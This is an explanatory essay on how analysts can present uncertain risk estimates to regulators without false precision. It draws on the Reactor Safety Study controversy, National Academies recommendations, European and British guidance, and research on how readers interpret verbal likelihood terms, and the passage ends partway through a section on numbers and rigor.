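# Presenting uncertain risk estimates to decision makers without false precision

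## What false precision is and why it matters to regulators

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Governments use risk estimates to decide how much of a chemical to allow in drinking water, whether to license a reactor, how to prepare for a new influenza virus, or what to require of companies that build advanced AI. Usually an analyst prepares the estimate, and an official, the decision maker, uses it to choose between options.

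Regulators often have to decide on thin evidence. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) gives the example that toxicologists may agree entirely about what a chemical does to laboratory animals and still disagree about what it does to people. The regulator still has to choose, because leaving the chemical alone is also a choice. Since 1996, Congress has required the US Environmental Protection Agency to publish, as far as practicable, a central estimate of risk for each drinking-water rule, together with any appropriate upper or lower bounds. An analyst can do little to improve the evidence before the deadline but can decide how to state it, and a busy decision maker will mostly see that statement.

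Nearly every way of stating a risk uses probability, which in this field usually means a degree of belief. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the formal definition of a person's probability for an event in terms of the gambles that person would take on it. An engineer who gives a dam a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing next year would consider a bet at those odds fair. Some people's degrees of belief match outcomes much better than others'. When US weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, but the foreign-policy experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for many years were generally overconfident.

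The engineer's 1 in 10,000 is a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity. A range runs from a lower to an upper value, such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and is of little use unless the reader knows how likely the true value is to fall within it, whether 50% or 90%. A probability distribution gives the likelihood of every possible value. For example, the engineer's distribution might include a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000 and an even chance that it is above 1 in 10,000. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the two ends of the engineer's range are two orders of magnitude apart.

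### Precision, accuracy and vagueness

False precision means stating an estimate more exactly than the evidence allows. Suppose an engineer has records from a few dozen similar dams and reports a risk of 1 in 8,130. Records from so few dams can't distinguish 1 in 8,130 from 1 in 5,000, so the evidence doesn't support most of those digits. A range can also be falsely precise if it is too narrow, and this is harder to spot because giving a range appears to acknowledge uncertainty. In 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency cited "false precision" as a reason for leaving a number out.

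False precision is different from inaccuracy, which is distance from the truth. If the dam's real risk happened to be 1 in 8,130, the engineer's estimate would be right by luck but still more exact than the evidence justified. False precision is also different from bias, which is a lean in one direction, such as safety regulators' habit of assuming the worst when unsure. An estimate can lean heavily toward caution and still come with an honest range.

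If a dam is estimated to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing next year, the outcome can't show that the estimate was wrong, because the estimate is compatible with the dam either standing or falling. A single event can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Decision makers therefore often can't check the accuracy of a rare-disaster estimate before acting, but they can ask whether the evidence supports that many digits or so narrow a range.

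The opposite error is vagueness, which leaves out what the analyst does know. In 1951, US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the founding figure of American intelligence analysis, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what probability they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, and a president who read the phrase could have taken it to mean either.

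In a more recent case, researchers asked a group of public-health experts in October 2005 how likely the H5N1 avian influenza virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most put the probability at around 10%. Technology experts at the same meeting gave higher figures. The most likely explanation, according to Issues in Science and Technology, is that they noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. But with an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, a 10% chance is enough to cause serious worry. The health experts' estimate was usable, but the heavy press coverage of the virus never included it.

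Experts stay vague partly because they fear false precision. In a 2007 assessment of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies explained that exact numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend." That worry is fair when an estimate is a single number given without a range, but it is a weaker reason to give no numbers at all, because the decision maker then has to guess how sure the experts are, and may guess badly.

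A single number can hide several kinds of uncertainty at once. One is natural variation: some dams are old and some are new, and an average describes neither. Another is uncertainty about the model or its inputs, such as when two respectable ways of predicting floods give different answers. A third is deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on a model or even list everything that might go wrong. A figure of 1 in 10,000 looks the same in all three cases, but a sensible official would respond differently to each, perhaps by inspecting the old dams in the first, funding research in the second and building in a wide margin of safety in the third.

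### The Reactor Safety Study

This problem came up in the 1970s, when the US government tried to calculate the risk from nuclear power. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, set up a study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a commission official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In its instructions to the team, the commission conceded that knowledge of rare accidents was probably too poor for the precision one would like, and asked the team to consider the resulting range in its predictions.

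No commercial reactor in the United States had ever melted its core, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate the probability by counting past meltdowns. Instead, they built it up from parts. They drew event trees, which start from one failure and follow everything that could happen next, and fault trees, which start from a failed system and work backward to its possible causes. Then they estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail and combined the results. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in a million. But this multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and a fire or an earthquake can cause all three at once.

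The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in October 1975. Its short executive summary put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For a person living near a reactor, it put the chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year. It also stated that, with 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed 1,000 people in an American town.

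The summary gave the uncertainty in small notes under three graphs. There the team put the probabilities within factors of "1/5 and 5" but did not specify what share of the possibilities those factors were meant to cover. The plain-language answer to the question "How likely is a core melt accident?" had no range. The range matters because a factor of five either way turns 1 in 20,000 into anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. For 100 reactors, the yearly chance of a core melt somewhere in the country is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 40.

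The team was much franker deeper in the full report. The engineers had found such large differences in the data on component failures that precise values "would have been meaningless", so they worked with upper and lower bounds. They also wrote that errors of a factor of ten or more could often be tolerable for probabilities this small. The technical addendum made clear how rough the figures were, but most officials presumably stopped at the summary and saw only the figure of 1 in 5 billion.

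Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In response, the commission appointed seven reviewers in 1977, led by Harold Lewis and including both past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and accepted its use of expert judgment. They pointed out that racetrack odds are based entirely on judgment, yet match the results remarkably well over the long run. But they objected to the study's claimed exactness. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They considered the factor of five too small and declined to replace it with another number.

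Their worst example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The team needed the probability that three neighboring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries, or 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the answer is 10⁻⁴ multiplied by itself three times, or 10⁻¹². If instead one failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound, assumed that the uncertainty between them followed a log-normal curve (one that is symmetrical in orders of magnitude), and so took the square root of their product:

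√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Had the team assumed an ordinary bell curve, it would have taken the plain average:

½ × (10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

The reviewers rounded the second answer to 10⁻⁶. The evidence favored neither curve, yet choosing between them changed the result by nearly three orders of magnitude. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote. When data are this poor, they preferred to give only bounds, without a point estimate, provided the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. They considered the lower bound of 10⁻¹² absurd.

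The control rods are an example of doubt about a model. The reviewers also found the other two kinds of doubt behind the headline figures. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Many of those others lacked an automatic pump shutoff. In the boiling-water reactor the team examined, that shutoff cut the calculated chance of a melt after one type of accident by a factor of ten. The deep uncertainty was that nobody could prove the trees contained every important path to disaster. Some reviewers thought any missing paths would multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and some admitted to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up."

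Lewis distinguished precision from accuracy. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, he said his group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk of an accident, and was sure only that it greatly understated the uncertainty. The Electric Power Research Institute's own reviews were more favorable. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's numbers could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four at most, and were probably too pessimistic. That may be right, but it mostly concerns the accuracy of the estimate rather than its stated uncertainty. If the true risk was far below the estimate, an uncertainty factor of five was still too narrow.

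The reviewers found that the executive summary, by far the most widely read part of the study among policymakers and the public, described the report poorly and did not emphasize the uncertainties enough. Lewis told the commission that the summary's real purpose was to assure the public that reactors were safe. The commission's 1975 press release repeated the 1 in 5 billion figure, and the long extracts from the release that the commission's chairman later sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979) contain no range.

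In December 1978 the commission's staff looked into whether any of this had led to bad decisions. A staff lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979; not the Lewis who led the review), passed their survey on to the parties in a licensing case. The survey found many mentions of the study but only a few cases in which it had played a substantive part in licensing, and three that needed another look. The commission's letters on the subject were worse, because most did not properly qualify the uncertainties, and the staff worried that the numbers might have calmed concerns that deserved an answer. The damage to licensing seems to have been limited, though the survey relied on the staff's own account of what had influenced them.

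In January 1979 the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. In the same statement it backed wider use of the study's methods, especially for comparing one accident path or reactor design with another. Science News reported the decision in *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), a headline that made the rejection sound broader than it was. As Hendrie told Congress, the commission also gave its staff new rules. Anyone who compared nuclear risks with other risks had to indicate how wide the uncertainty was, and nobody was to send out the study or its summary without a copy of the Lewis review.

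## What the National Academies and other official guides advise

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1979 rules for its staff covered one study of one technology. The National Academies, a private nonprofit that advises the US government on science, have given more general advice. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requested their 2013 report, *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty*. The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the Academies, convened the committee that wrote it.

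The EPA wanted guidance for its decision makers and their state and local partners. The Institute of Medicine listed five questions in the committee's charge: how uncertainty affects public health decisions; whether other health agencies had tools worth adopting; what other uses numerical uncertainty estimates might have, such as choosing which research to fund; how to communicate uncertainty to officials, journalists and citizens; and what would make all this hard for the EPA to do. The committee found few tools to recommend from the other agencies, because they used much the same methods as the EPA.

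By then the EPA was good at analyzing uncertainty. It had helped develop the use of Monte Carlo analysis for environmental risks, in which a computer runs a model many times, each time picking the inputs at random from a range of plausible values. The committee praised this work but thought too little of it reached the people making the decisions.

### Ranges in the appendix

The Institute of Medicine committee looked at the Environmental Protection Agency's documents on arsenic in drinking water, on methylmercury, and on the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which capped sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions in 28 eastern states. The agency had run numerous uncertainty analyses for these decisions, but the committee found that it often put them in appendixes and that the ranges did not necessarily appear in the summaries and summary tables. The Reactor Safety Study had the same fault almost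 forty years earlier. The committee also quoted a harsher outside review of four of the agency's air-pollution analyses, published by Alan Krupnick and colleagues in 2006. That review found more uncertainty analysis than before, but found that the documents did not adequately represent the uncertainty around their best estimates.

One of the agency's own tables from 2008 shows that it could do better. The table compares two strategies for reducing fine particles in the air. The first would prevent about 5,000 nonfatal heart attacks in 2020, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,500 to 7,500. The second, stricter strategy would prevent 8,700, with an interval of 4,300 to 13,000. An official can see from the table that either figure could be off by about half. The stricter strategy should still prevent more heart attacks even though the two ranges overlap, because the uncertainty about how particles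 affect the heart presumably applies to both strategies and would move both figures in the same direction.

Most of the agency's uncertainty work was about health. It gave much less attention to uncertainty about what a rule would cost or whether the necessary technology would work, and the committee called the information on uncertainty in cost–benefit assessments "often arcane, hard to locate". This can mislead a decision maker even when the health estimate is presented honestly. If the benefits are given as a wide range and the cost as a single figure, the cost looks more certain than the benefits, though it may not be. The committee wanted the agency to describe both kinds of uncertainty and to check its past forecasts of costs and technologies against what happened.

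### The recommendations

The committee's formal advice is in *Synthesis and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the National Academies report. Recommendation 1 covers decision documents, which include both the papers staff send to the decision maker and those that announce a decision. These documents should describe the uncertainties in the health assessment, identify the ones that need to be addressed, and explain how they affect the decision. They should also state explicitly that uncertainty is inherent in science.

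Explaining how uncertainty affects the decision is the hardest part of this, and probably the most useful. Suppose a staff paper warns that the estimate for a chemical comes from experiments on rats. An official can do very little with that warning alone. The paper would help more by adding that the cheaper of two filters would be enough if people turn out to be ten times less sensitive than rats, because the official could then see how the uncertainty affects the choice. The committee also hoped that regular disclosure would make it harder for opponents of a rule to use uncertainty as a reason for delay, and that readers would come to see it as normal. That seems plausible, but the committee did not present it as a finding. It was firmer that when uncertainties are so large that they could undermine a decision, analysts should tell the decision maker as soon as possible, while there is still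 time to change the schedule or the objectives.

Under Recommendation 7, some description of uncertainty is always important, but the agency should do elaborate quantitative analysis only where the results could change its decision. The committee's test is whether the agency would choose the same rule even with perfect information. If it would, the analysis isn't worth doing. This limit mattered in practice because concerns about uncertainty had already delayed the agency's rulemaking on dioxin.

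To illustrate the test, suppose a water filter costs $20 million a year and the agency values each life saved at $10 million, so the filter is worth buying if it saves more than two lives a year. If analysts are nearly certain that it would save between 4 and 400 lives a year, the agency should buy it at either end of the range, and narrowing the range would waste money even though it covers two orders of magnitude. If the range is instead 1 to 4, the estimate is far more exact, but the right decision depends on where in the range the truth lies. The width of a range is therefore a poor guide to how much the uncertainty matters unless the analyst knows where the decision would change.

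Analysts may not know whether an uncertainty matters until they have analyzed it. The Institute of Medicine committee therefore recommended, in its report's chapter on decision making, starting early with a rough analysis. Before the detailed work begins, analysts, decision makers and the people a rule would affect should agree on the options and list what could change the choice. Ranges from the existing literature will sometimes be enough for this first pass.

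Two shorter recommendations concern openness. Senior managers should explain the basis of their decisions, including how far uncertainty influenced them (Recommendation 8.1). The agency's documents should distinguish uncertainties that research can reduce in the near term from those it can't (Recommendation 8.2). An official needs this distinction to decide whether to act now or wait for another study, and a range alone doesn't provide it.

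In Recommendation 9.1, the committee asked the agency to fund or conduct research on communicating uncertainty, compile the best practices, and systematically evaluate its own communications. This work was needed because, as the committee admitted, no definitive research supported one best approach for all audiences. The committee said that each situation would probably need its own strategy. It was more definite that anyone who gives decision makers a likelihood term, such as "unlikely", should put a number beside it. For mixed audiences, it thought a combination of numbers, words and graphs would often work best.

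### When uncertainty needs the most attention

Officials have limited time, and a document that treats every doubt as equally important is little help to them. The committee reprinted a list of the situations in which reporting uncertainty matters most, taken from Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Wardekker's *Uncertainty Communication* (2007), the basis of the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's guidance. Uncertainty deserves more attention when it is large and greatly affects the advice, when the estimate is close to a legal limit or policy target, when erring in one direction would have very different consequences from erring in the other, and when catastrophe or morally unacceptable damage is possible.

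The Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, a guide by and for British government analysts, uses a 1997 flood as a warning. Two months ahead, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city prepared its levees for 51 feet, but the river reached 54 feet and caused several billion dollars of damage. The forecast was uncertain by about 9 feet either way, giving a range of 40 to 58 feet, and the top of that range was well above the levees. The Weather Service hadn't communicated this uncertainty. An error in the other direction would have done much less harm, because the city would only have wasted some money on levees.

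According to the Toolkit, the city could have avoided the damage if it had known the range. That may be a little too confident, because someone would still have had to approve higher levees, pay for them and finish them in time. But a forecast of 49 feet without a range made a two-foot margin look safe.

The rest of the Dutch list is about people more than numbers. Analysts should take extra care when stakeholders disagree, when some of them reject value judgments in the assessment, and when the subject is frightening or likely to attract the press. They should do the same when the audience has misunderstood the subject before, or is likely to distrust the analysts or any finding that the risk is low.

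The 2013 committee noted that reporting a very wide range can make a disaster seem like a real possibility even when it is extremely unlikely. The solution is presumably to state how likely the upper end is, since cutting the range short would hide the outcome that the official most needs to consider.

### Variation and lack of knowledge

Some experts the committee cited disagreed about whether analysts should separate natural variation from lack of knowledge when they report to decision makers. Vicki Bier, a risk analyst, argued in 2001 that they should, because more research can reduce only the lack of knowledge. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion argued in their 1990 textbook on uncertainty that the distinction usually isn't useful, since it can make an analysis too complicated and confuse the reader.

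Two hypothetical cities illustrate Bier's case. Each has a million people and a different chemical in its water, and the average resident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the chemical. In the first city, 1% of people are sensitive to the chemical and each of them has a 1 in 100 chance of death, while everyone else is safe. About 100 people will die. In the second city, everyone is equally sensitive, but scientists don't know whether the chemical is harmful. They put the chance at 1%, and if it is harmful, each resident has a 1 in 100 chance of death. Most likely nobody will die, but there is a 1% chance of about 10,000 deaths.

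The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cities, but an official would want to find and protect the sensitive people in the first city and test the chemical in the second. Bier suggested that if there is no time for more research, an official might give priority to a risk like the second city's, perhaps because a bad surprise there would affect everybody at once.

Morgan and Henrion's objection has force too, because stating both kinds of uncertainty means putting one probability inside another. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the European Union, addresses this problem in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019). Hart, Maxim and colleagues give the example of a 10% probability that 10% of people have exposures above a safe dose, which many readers would find hard to follow. They suggest using percentages for the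 experts' certainty and counts for the population, as in "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected". This keeps the distinction without technical terms.

The 2013 committee did not formally settle the dispute, but Recommendation 8.2 is close to Bier's position. Bier separates uncertainty that research could reduce in principle from uncertainty it could not, while the committee considers how soon research could reduce it. The committee counted a lack of knowledge as deep uncertainty if research could not reduce it before the decision was due. This makes its distinction more useful to an official with a deadline. Morgan and Henrion's warning still applies when both kinds of uncertainty would lead to the same action, because the extra layer then gives the reader more work with no benefit.

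### Advice before and after 2013

Some of this advice was not new. By the committee's account, an earlier Academies report, the National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), had already told agencies not to minimize uncertainty, to disclose disagreements between scientists, and to give some indication of how confident they were in an estimate. It had also defined risk communication as a two-way exchange, in which agencies hear the public's concerns as well as inform the public. The 2013 committee added more advice about the decision itself, saying that analysts should plan their work around the choice the official faces and explain how uncertainty affected it.

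The EPA put many of these older ideas into its guidance, including a 2007 workbook on risk communication. But the guidance was not agency-wide policy, and the committee could not tell how much the agency's offices used it. Twenty-four years after the 1989 report, the ranges were still often in the appendixes. This is a reason not to assume that the 2013 recommendations changed the agency's practice, since the agency had asked for them but was free to ignore them.

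Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2008), in *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments*, reported that people in the Netherlands who work between science and policy thought it important to hear about uncertainty but wanted the information to be concise and relevant to policy. The researchers recommended disclosing uncertainty progressively, with different amounts of detail in different parts of a report, because readers have different needs and pay attention to different parts. The 2013 committee similarly suggested that in electronic documents, a short summary of the uncertainty could link to the full analysis.

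Progressive disclosure can avoid the habit that the committee criticized if the summary includes the range and the appendix explains how it was derived. A range takes up hardly more room than a single number, so it fits in the summary. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, judges information about uncertainty by both "what is said" and "where it's said".

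The European guidance is the most detailed of the guides. Hart and colleagues identify eight ways in which a scientific assessment can express uncertainty, from a bare description of its source to a full probability distribution, and give separate instructions for different audiences. Several of these instructions deal with false precision. Assessors should usually give no more than one or two significant figures, and should never give a range without the probability that the true value lies inside it. They should call the middle figure a "central estimate" rather than a "best estimate", which might lead people to focus on it too much. They should still consider including a central estimate, because people who see only a range tend to focus on one of its ends.

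In the United Kingdom, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out the government's general standards for analysis. It treats uncertainty as inherent in the inputs and outputs of any analysis, and it requires analysts to describe the limits on how others may use their work. For practical advice, it refers them to the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit, which the Government Actuary's Department developed with eight other departments and a public sector organization. The toolkit's front page describes it as "good, not best, practice" and as a suggested set of guidelines.

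The Toolkit's chapter *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends ranges wherever possible, such as "between 1,200 and 1,800" instead of "1,500". A long list of caveats is unhelpful, so analysts should state two or three important ones at the start and explain why they matter. They should ask how much risk the decision maker wants to plan for, rather than use a 95% interval by habit.

The same chapter also warns that, even after an analyst briefs an official well, the official's staff may pass on the central number without the range, leaving the minister with false precision that the analyst never wrote. Most of the other advice overlooks this danger. The suggested defenses are to explain to colleagues why the central number could mislead on its own and to ask to see later documents before they go out. Neither is very strong, because an analyst may have little say over what a minister's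 office sends. Putting the range in the same sentence as the number would probably help more, since anyone removing it would have to rewrite the sentence.

### Where the guides conflict

The guides agree on the main points: analysts should disclose uncertainty, attach numbers to words where possible, and fit the message to the audience and the decision. But they conflict on several practical matters, so an analyst cannot follow all of them at once.

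The most serious conflict is over conclusions stated without any uncertainty. European law, or the officials who request an assessment, sometimes require a plain answer such as "safe" or "not safe". Hart and colleagues tell communicators to leave the uncertainty out of the main message in these cases, though they may mention it in supporting material if the assessment reports it. An official who is told only "safe" can't tell whether the experts were 99% sure or 80% sure. The 2013 committee would have objected, because this again puts the uncertainty where a busy reader is least likely to see it. The European authority has a reason that the EPA lacks. It only assesses risks, while the European Commission decides what to do about them. When the law requires a yes or no, the assessors have little choice, though they can still answer that they are unable to conclude.

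The guides also differ on framing. The British advice is to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure, so that the reader does not forget the smaller one. Hart and colleagues want messages for the general public to give only the likelier outcome, such as "95% certain" that something won't happen, because they worry that readers would mistake "5% certain" for support for the unlikely outcome. Their concern about the word "certain" is fair, but for a rare disaster the British approach seems safer, because the 5% chance is why the official is reading the document.

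A smaller disagreement concerns percentages and counts. The Toolkit tells analysts to use one format throughout a report, while the European advice deliberately mixes them, as in the sentence about sheep. Both rules aim to prevent confusion, but the European one works better when an analyst has to state both how common a harm is and how sure the experts are.

### How much rests on experiment

Experiments support less of this advice than its confident wording might suggest. In one study that the 2013 committee cited, physicians had to work out how often a screening test for cancer gives a false positive. Only 1 of 24 got it right from percentages, compared with 16 of 24 from counts of people. But Hart and colleagues point out that many such studies required people to combine several probabilities, whereas an official usually receives the final figure. In a study of weather forecasts where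 people didn't have to do this, they understood percentages better. The British guidance considers neither format clearly better and recommends choosing based on what the audience is used to.

The European guidance is the most open about the basis for its advice. Hart and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and listed the study or reasoning behind each instruction. They also drew on focus groups from 2016 and an online survey from 2017, and acknowledged flaws in the design and execution of both. Most of the published experiments had measured how people felt about a risk after reading about it, rather than whether they understood it. Few had tested probabilities that express degrees of belief about single events, the kind regulators get for rare disasters. The 2013 committee similarly complained that most of the research consisted of small studies, often on students or volunteers.

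The evidence on trust is also mixed. Guidance for British analysts cites recent research showing that being open about uncertainty does not undermine trust in their work. Yet the same chapter warns that decision makers may lose confidence in an analysis when they see how uncertain it is. The 2013 committee found limited evidence that openness increases trust and better evidence that secrecy reduces it. Hart and colleagues add that people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance somewhere between 20% and 40%. An official may therefore like an estimate less when it comes with a range, but that is hardly a reason to hide the range.

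All the guides are weakest on deep uncertainty. *Resources for civil servants and government officials*, a reading list from IPUR, a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, notes that official guides, including the British one, give it limited coverage. The Toolkit does warn analysts not to present a range as final if they know it omits substantial uncertainties, and suggests that giving no number may be better when they can quantify very little. Hart and colleagues allow assessors to give no probability if they state explicitly that they cannot give one.

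The 2013 committee doubted that collecting more data or asking more experts would help much when the main parties to a decision disagree about the model or the starting probabilities. It recommended describing several ways things could go badly and looking for a policy that would work acceptably in all of them. The official would then have to revisit the decision as knowledge improved.

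## Likelihood in words and in numbers

People who use likelihood terms professionally can mean very different things by them. In a study that Granger Morgan published in 1998, members of the executive committee of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board gave the probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely" when judging whether a chemical causes cancer. The Institute of Medicine committee recounted that the lowest probability members would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude, and the highest they would call "not likely" varied by more than five. If the strictest member required at least a 1 in 10 chance before calling a chemical a likely carcinogen, the least strict would have used the same word at 1 in 100,000. The ranges for the two terms overlapped, so some members could call a probability "likely" that others would call "not likely".

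Some of the spread may have come from ambiguity in the question, since one member could have been thinking of the chance that a chemical causes cancer at all, and another of the risk to a single exposed person. But an official reading the word in a report would face the same ambiguity. Morgan concluded that descriptions of uncertainty convey little or no useful information without at least some numbers. That is slightly too strong, since one adviser's words can still rank several chemicals, but an official who gets only words from five advisers cannot compare their answers.

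This kind of confusion has had serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance" (as retold in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The person who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favorable.

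### Fixed vocabularies

The usual remedy is to publish a short list of terms and tie each to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, set out a scale of seven terms for its 2007 report. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick, a different seven-term scale that British intelligence analysts use.

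| IPCC term | Probability | UK intelligence term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
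| Very unlikely | Below 10% | Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |

The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, and none contains exactly 50%. The two scales also conflict. A British intelligence analyst would call a 15% chance "highly unlikely", but a climate scientist would consider it too probable to be "very unlikely". An official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale applies.

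The UK government says it uses words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and readers might take a figure such as 55% as more precise than it is. It pairs the yardstick with a separate rating of how good the evidence is. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use any other probability wording should explain what they mean by it. Using the yardstick helps analysts because they have to decide which band they believe in, but it helps readers only if they know the bands.

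### How readers interpret the IPCC's terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how readers interpret the panel's statements of likelihood. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some with altered wording. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

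One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time. The other two groups saw a range of numbers beside the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's full band or a narrower one inside it.

Without numbers in the sentences, volunteers took the terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The median reading of "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, was 33%. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although it should mean more than 90%. The table helped only a little. For the four main terms, 13.5% of the ranges given by volunteers who could consult it fell entirely within the IPCC's bands, compared with 6.1% for those who couldn't.

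Putting numbers in the sentence worked better. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, and the median for "very likely" rose from 86% to 90%. The share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell from 53% to 41%, so many readers still gave estimates outside a range printed in the sentence. Volunteers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves, so they apparently noticed how exact the statement was meant to be.

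The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences with these terms contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes... will not continue", and later research cited by the Institute of Medicine found double negatives especially confusing. But the general pattern held up in a much larger study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which tested 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper Budescu wrote for an IPCC meeting in 2016, put the total at almost 11,000 valid responses. Readers in every sample took the statements as less extreme than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the term brought readers closer to the intended meaning and made their interpretations more alike across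 languages.

Another approach is to base the bands on the meanings readers already give the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built vocabularies this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. For the climate terms, they set the bands using American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. The new bands contained about 40% of those answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own, but still missed most of them.

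These experiments tested the general public rather than ministers or regulators. Officials who use a scale every week may learn it. But the Science Advisory Board's members were experts in their subject, and their disagreement was far larger than any Budescu found, so expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent it.

### One word for every rare disaster

Fixed scales are least useful for very small probabilities, which regulators of rare disasters most need to tell apart. On the British yardstick, 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion are both a "remote chance". If the disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 in the first case and one-thousandth of a death in the second. The first risk would justify an expensive precaution, and the second almost none. The IPCC's lowest band is narrower, covering 0–1% instead of 0–5%, but it also includes every probability down to zero.

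The word "remote" can describe very different probabilities. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the yearly chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 and the yearly chance of death for someone living nearby at 1 in 5 billion. Both would be "remote", and so would every answer in the dispute over the control rods.

British emergency planners need finer distinctions than the yardstick offers. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government's national risk assessment generally includes an event only if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. The yardstick's "remote chance" covers every probability from that threshold up to 1 in 20, a 5,000-fold range, as well as the lower probabilities that the assessment generally excludes.

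Redrawing the bands to match ordinary usage would make the bottom band even wider, because Budescu found that the IPCC's band for "very unlikely" is much narrower than what people naturally mean by the phrase. Adding more terms wouldn't help much either, because English has no familiar words that separate 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

Budescu's other proposal, which is more useful here, keeps the word but lets authors print a narrower range beside it when they know enough, as in "likely (65%–75%)". An analyst could similarly write "remote chance (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000)", but Budescu and colleagues didn't test ranges this low, so how well officials would read them is unknown. The description of the event needs as much care as the number. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers of "a large abrupt transition" in an ocean current may disagree about what counts as large, whatever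 the stated probability.

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigor?

The main objection to using numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. This objection assumes that the evidence can't support an exact probability, that readers take a number as a sign of strong evidence, and that this makes their decisions worse. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, argues for the first assumption. He says only greater conviction separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, and that the analyst is really relying on gut feeling.

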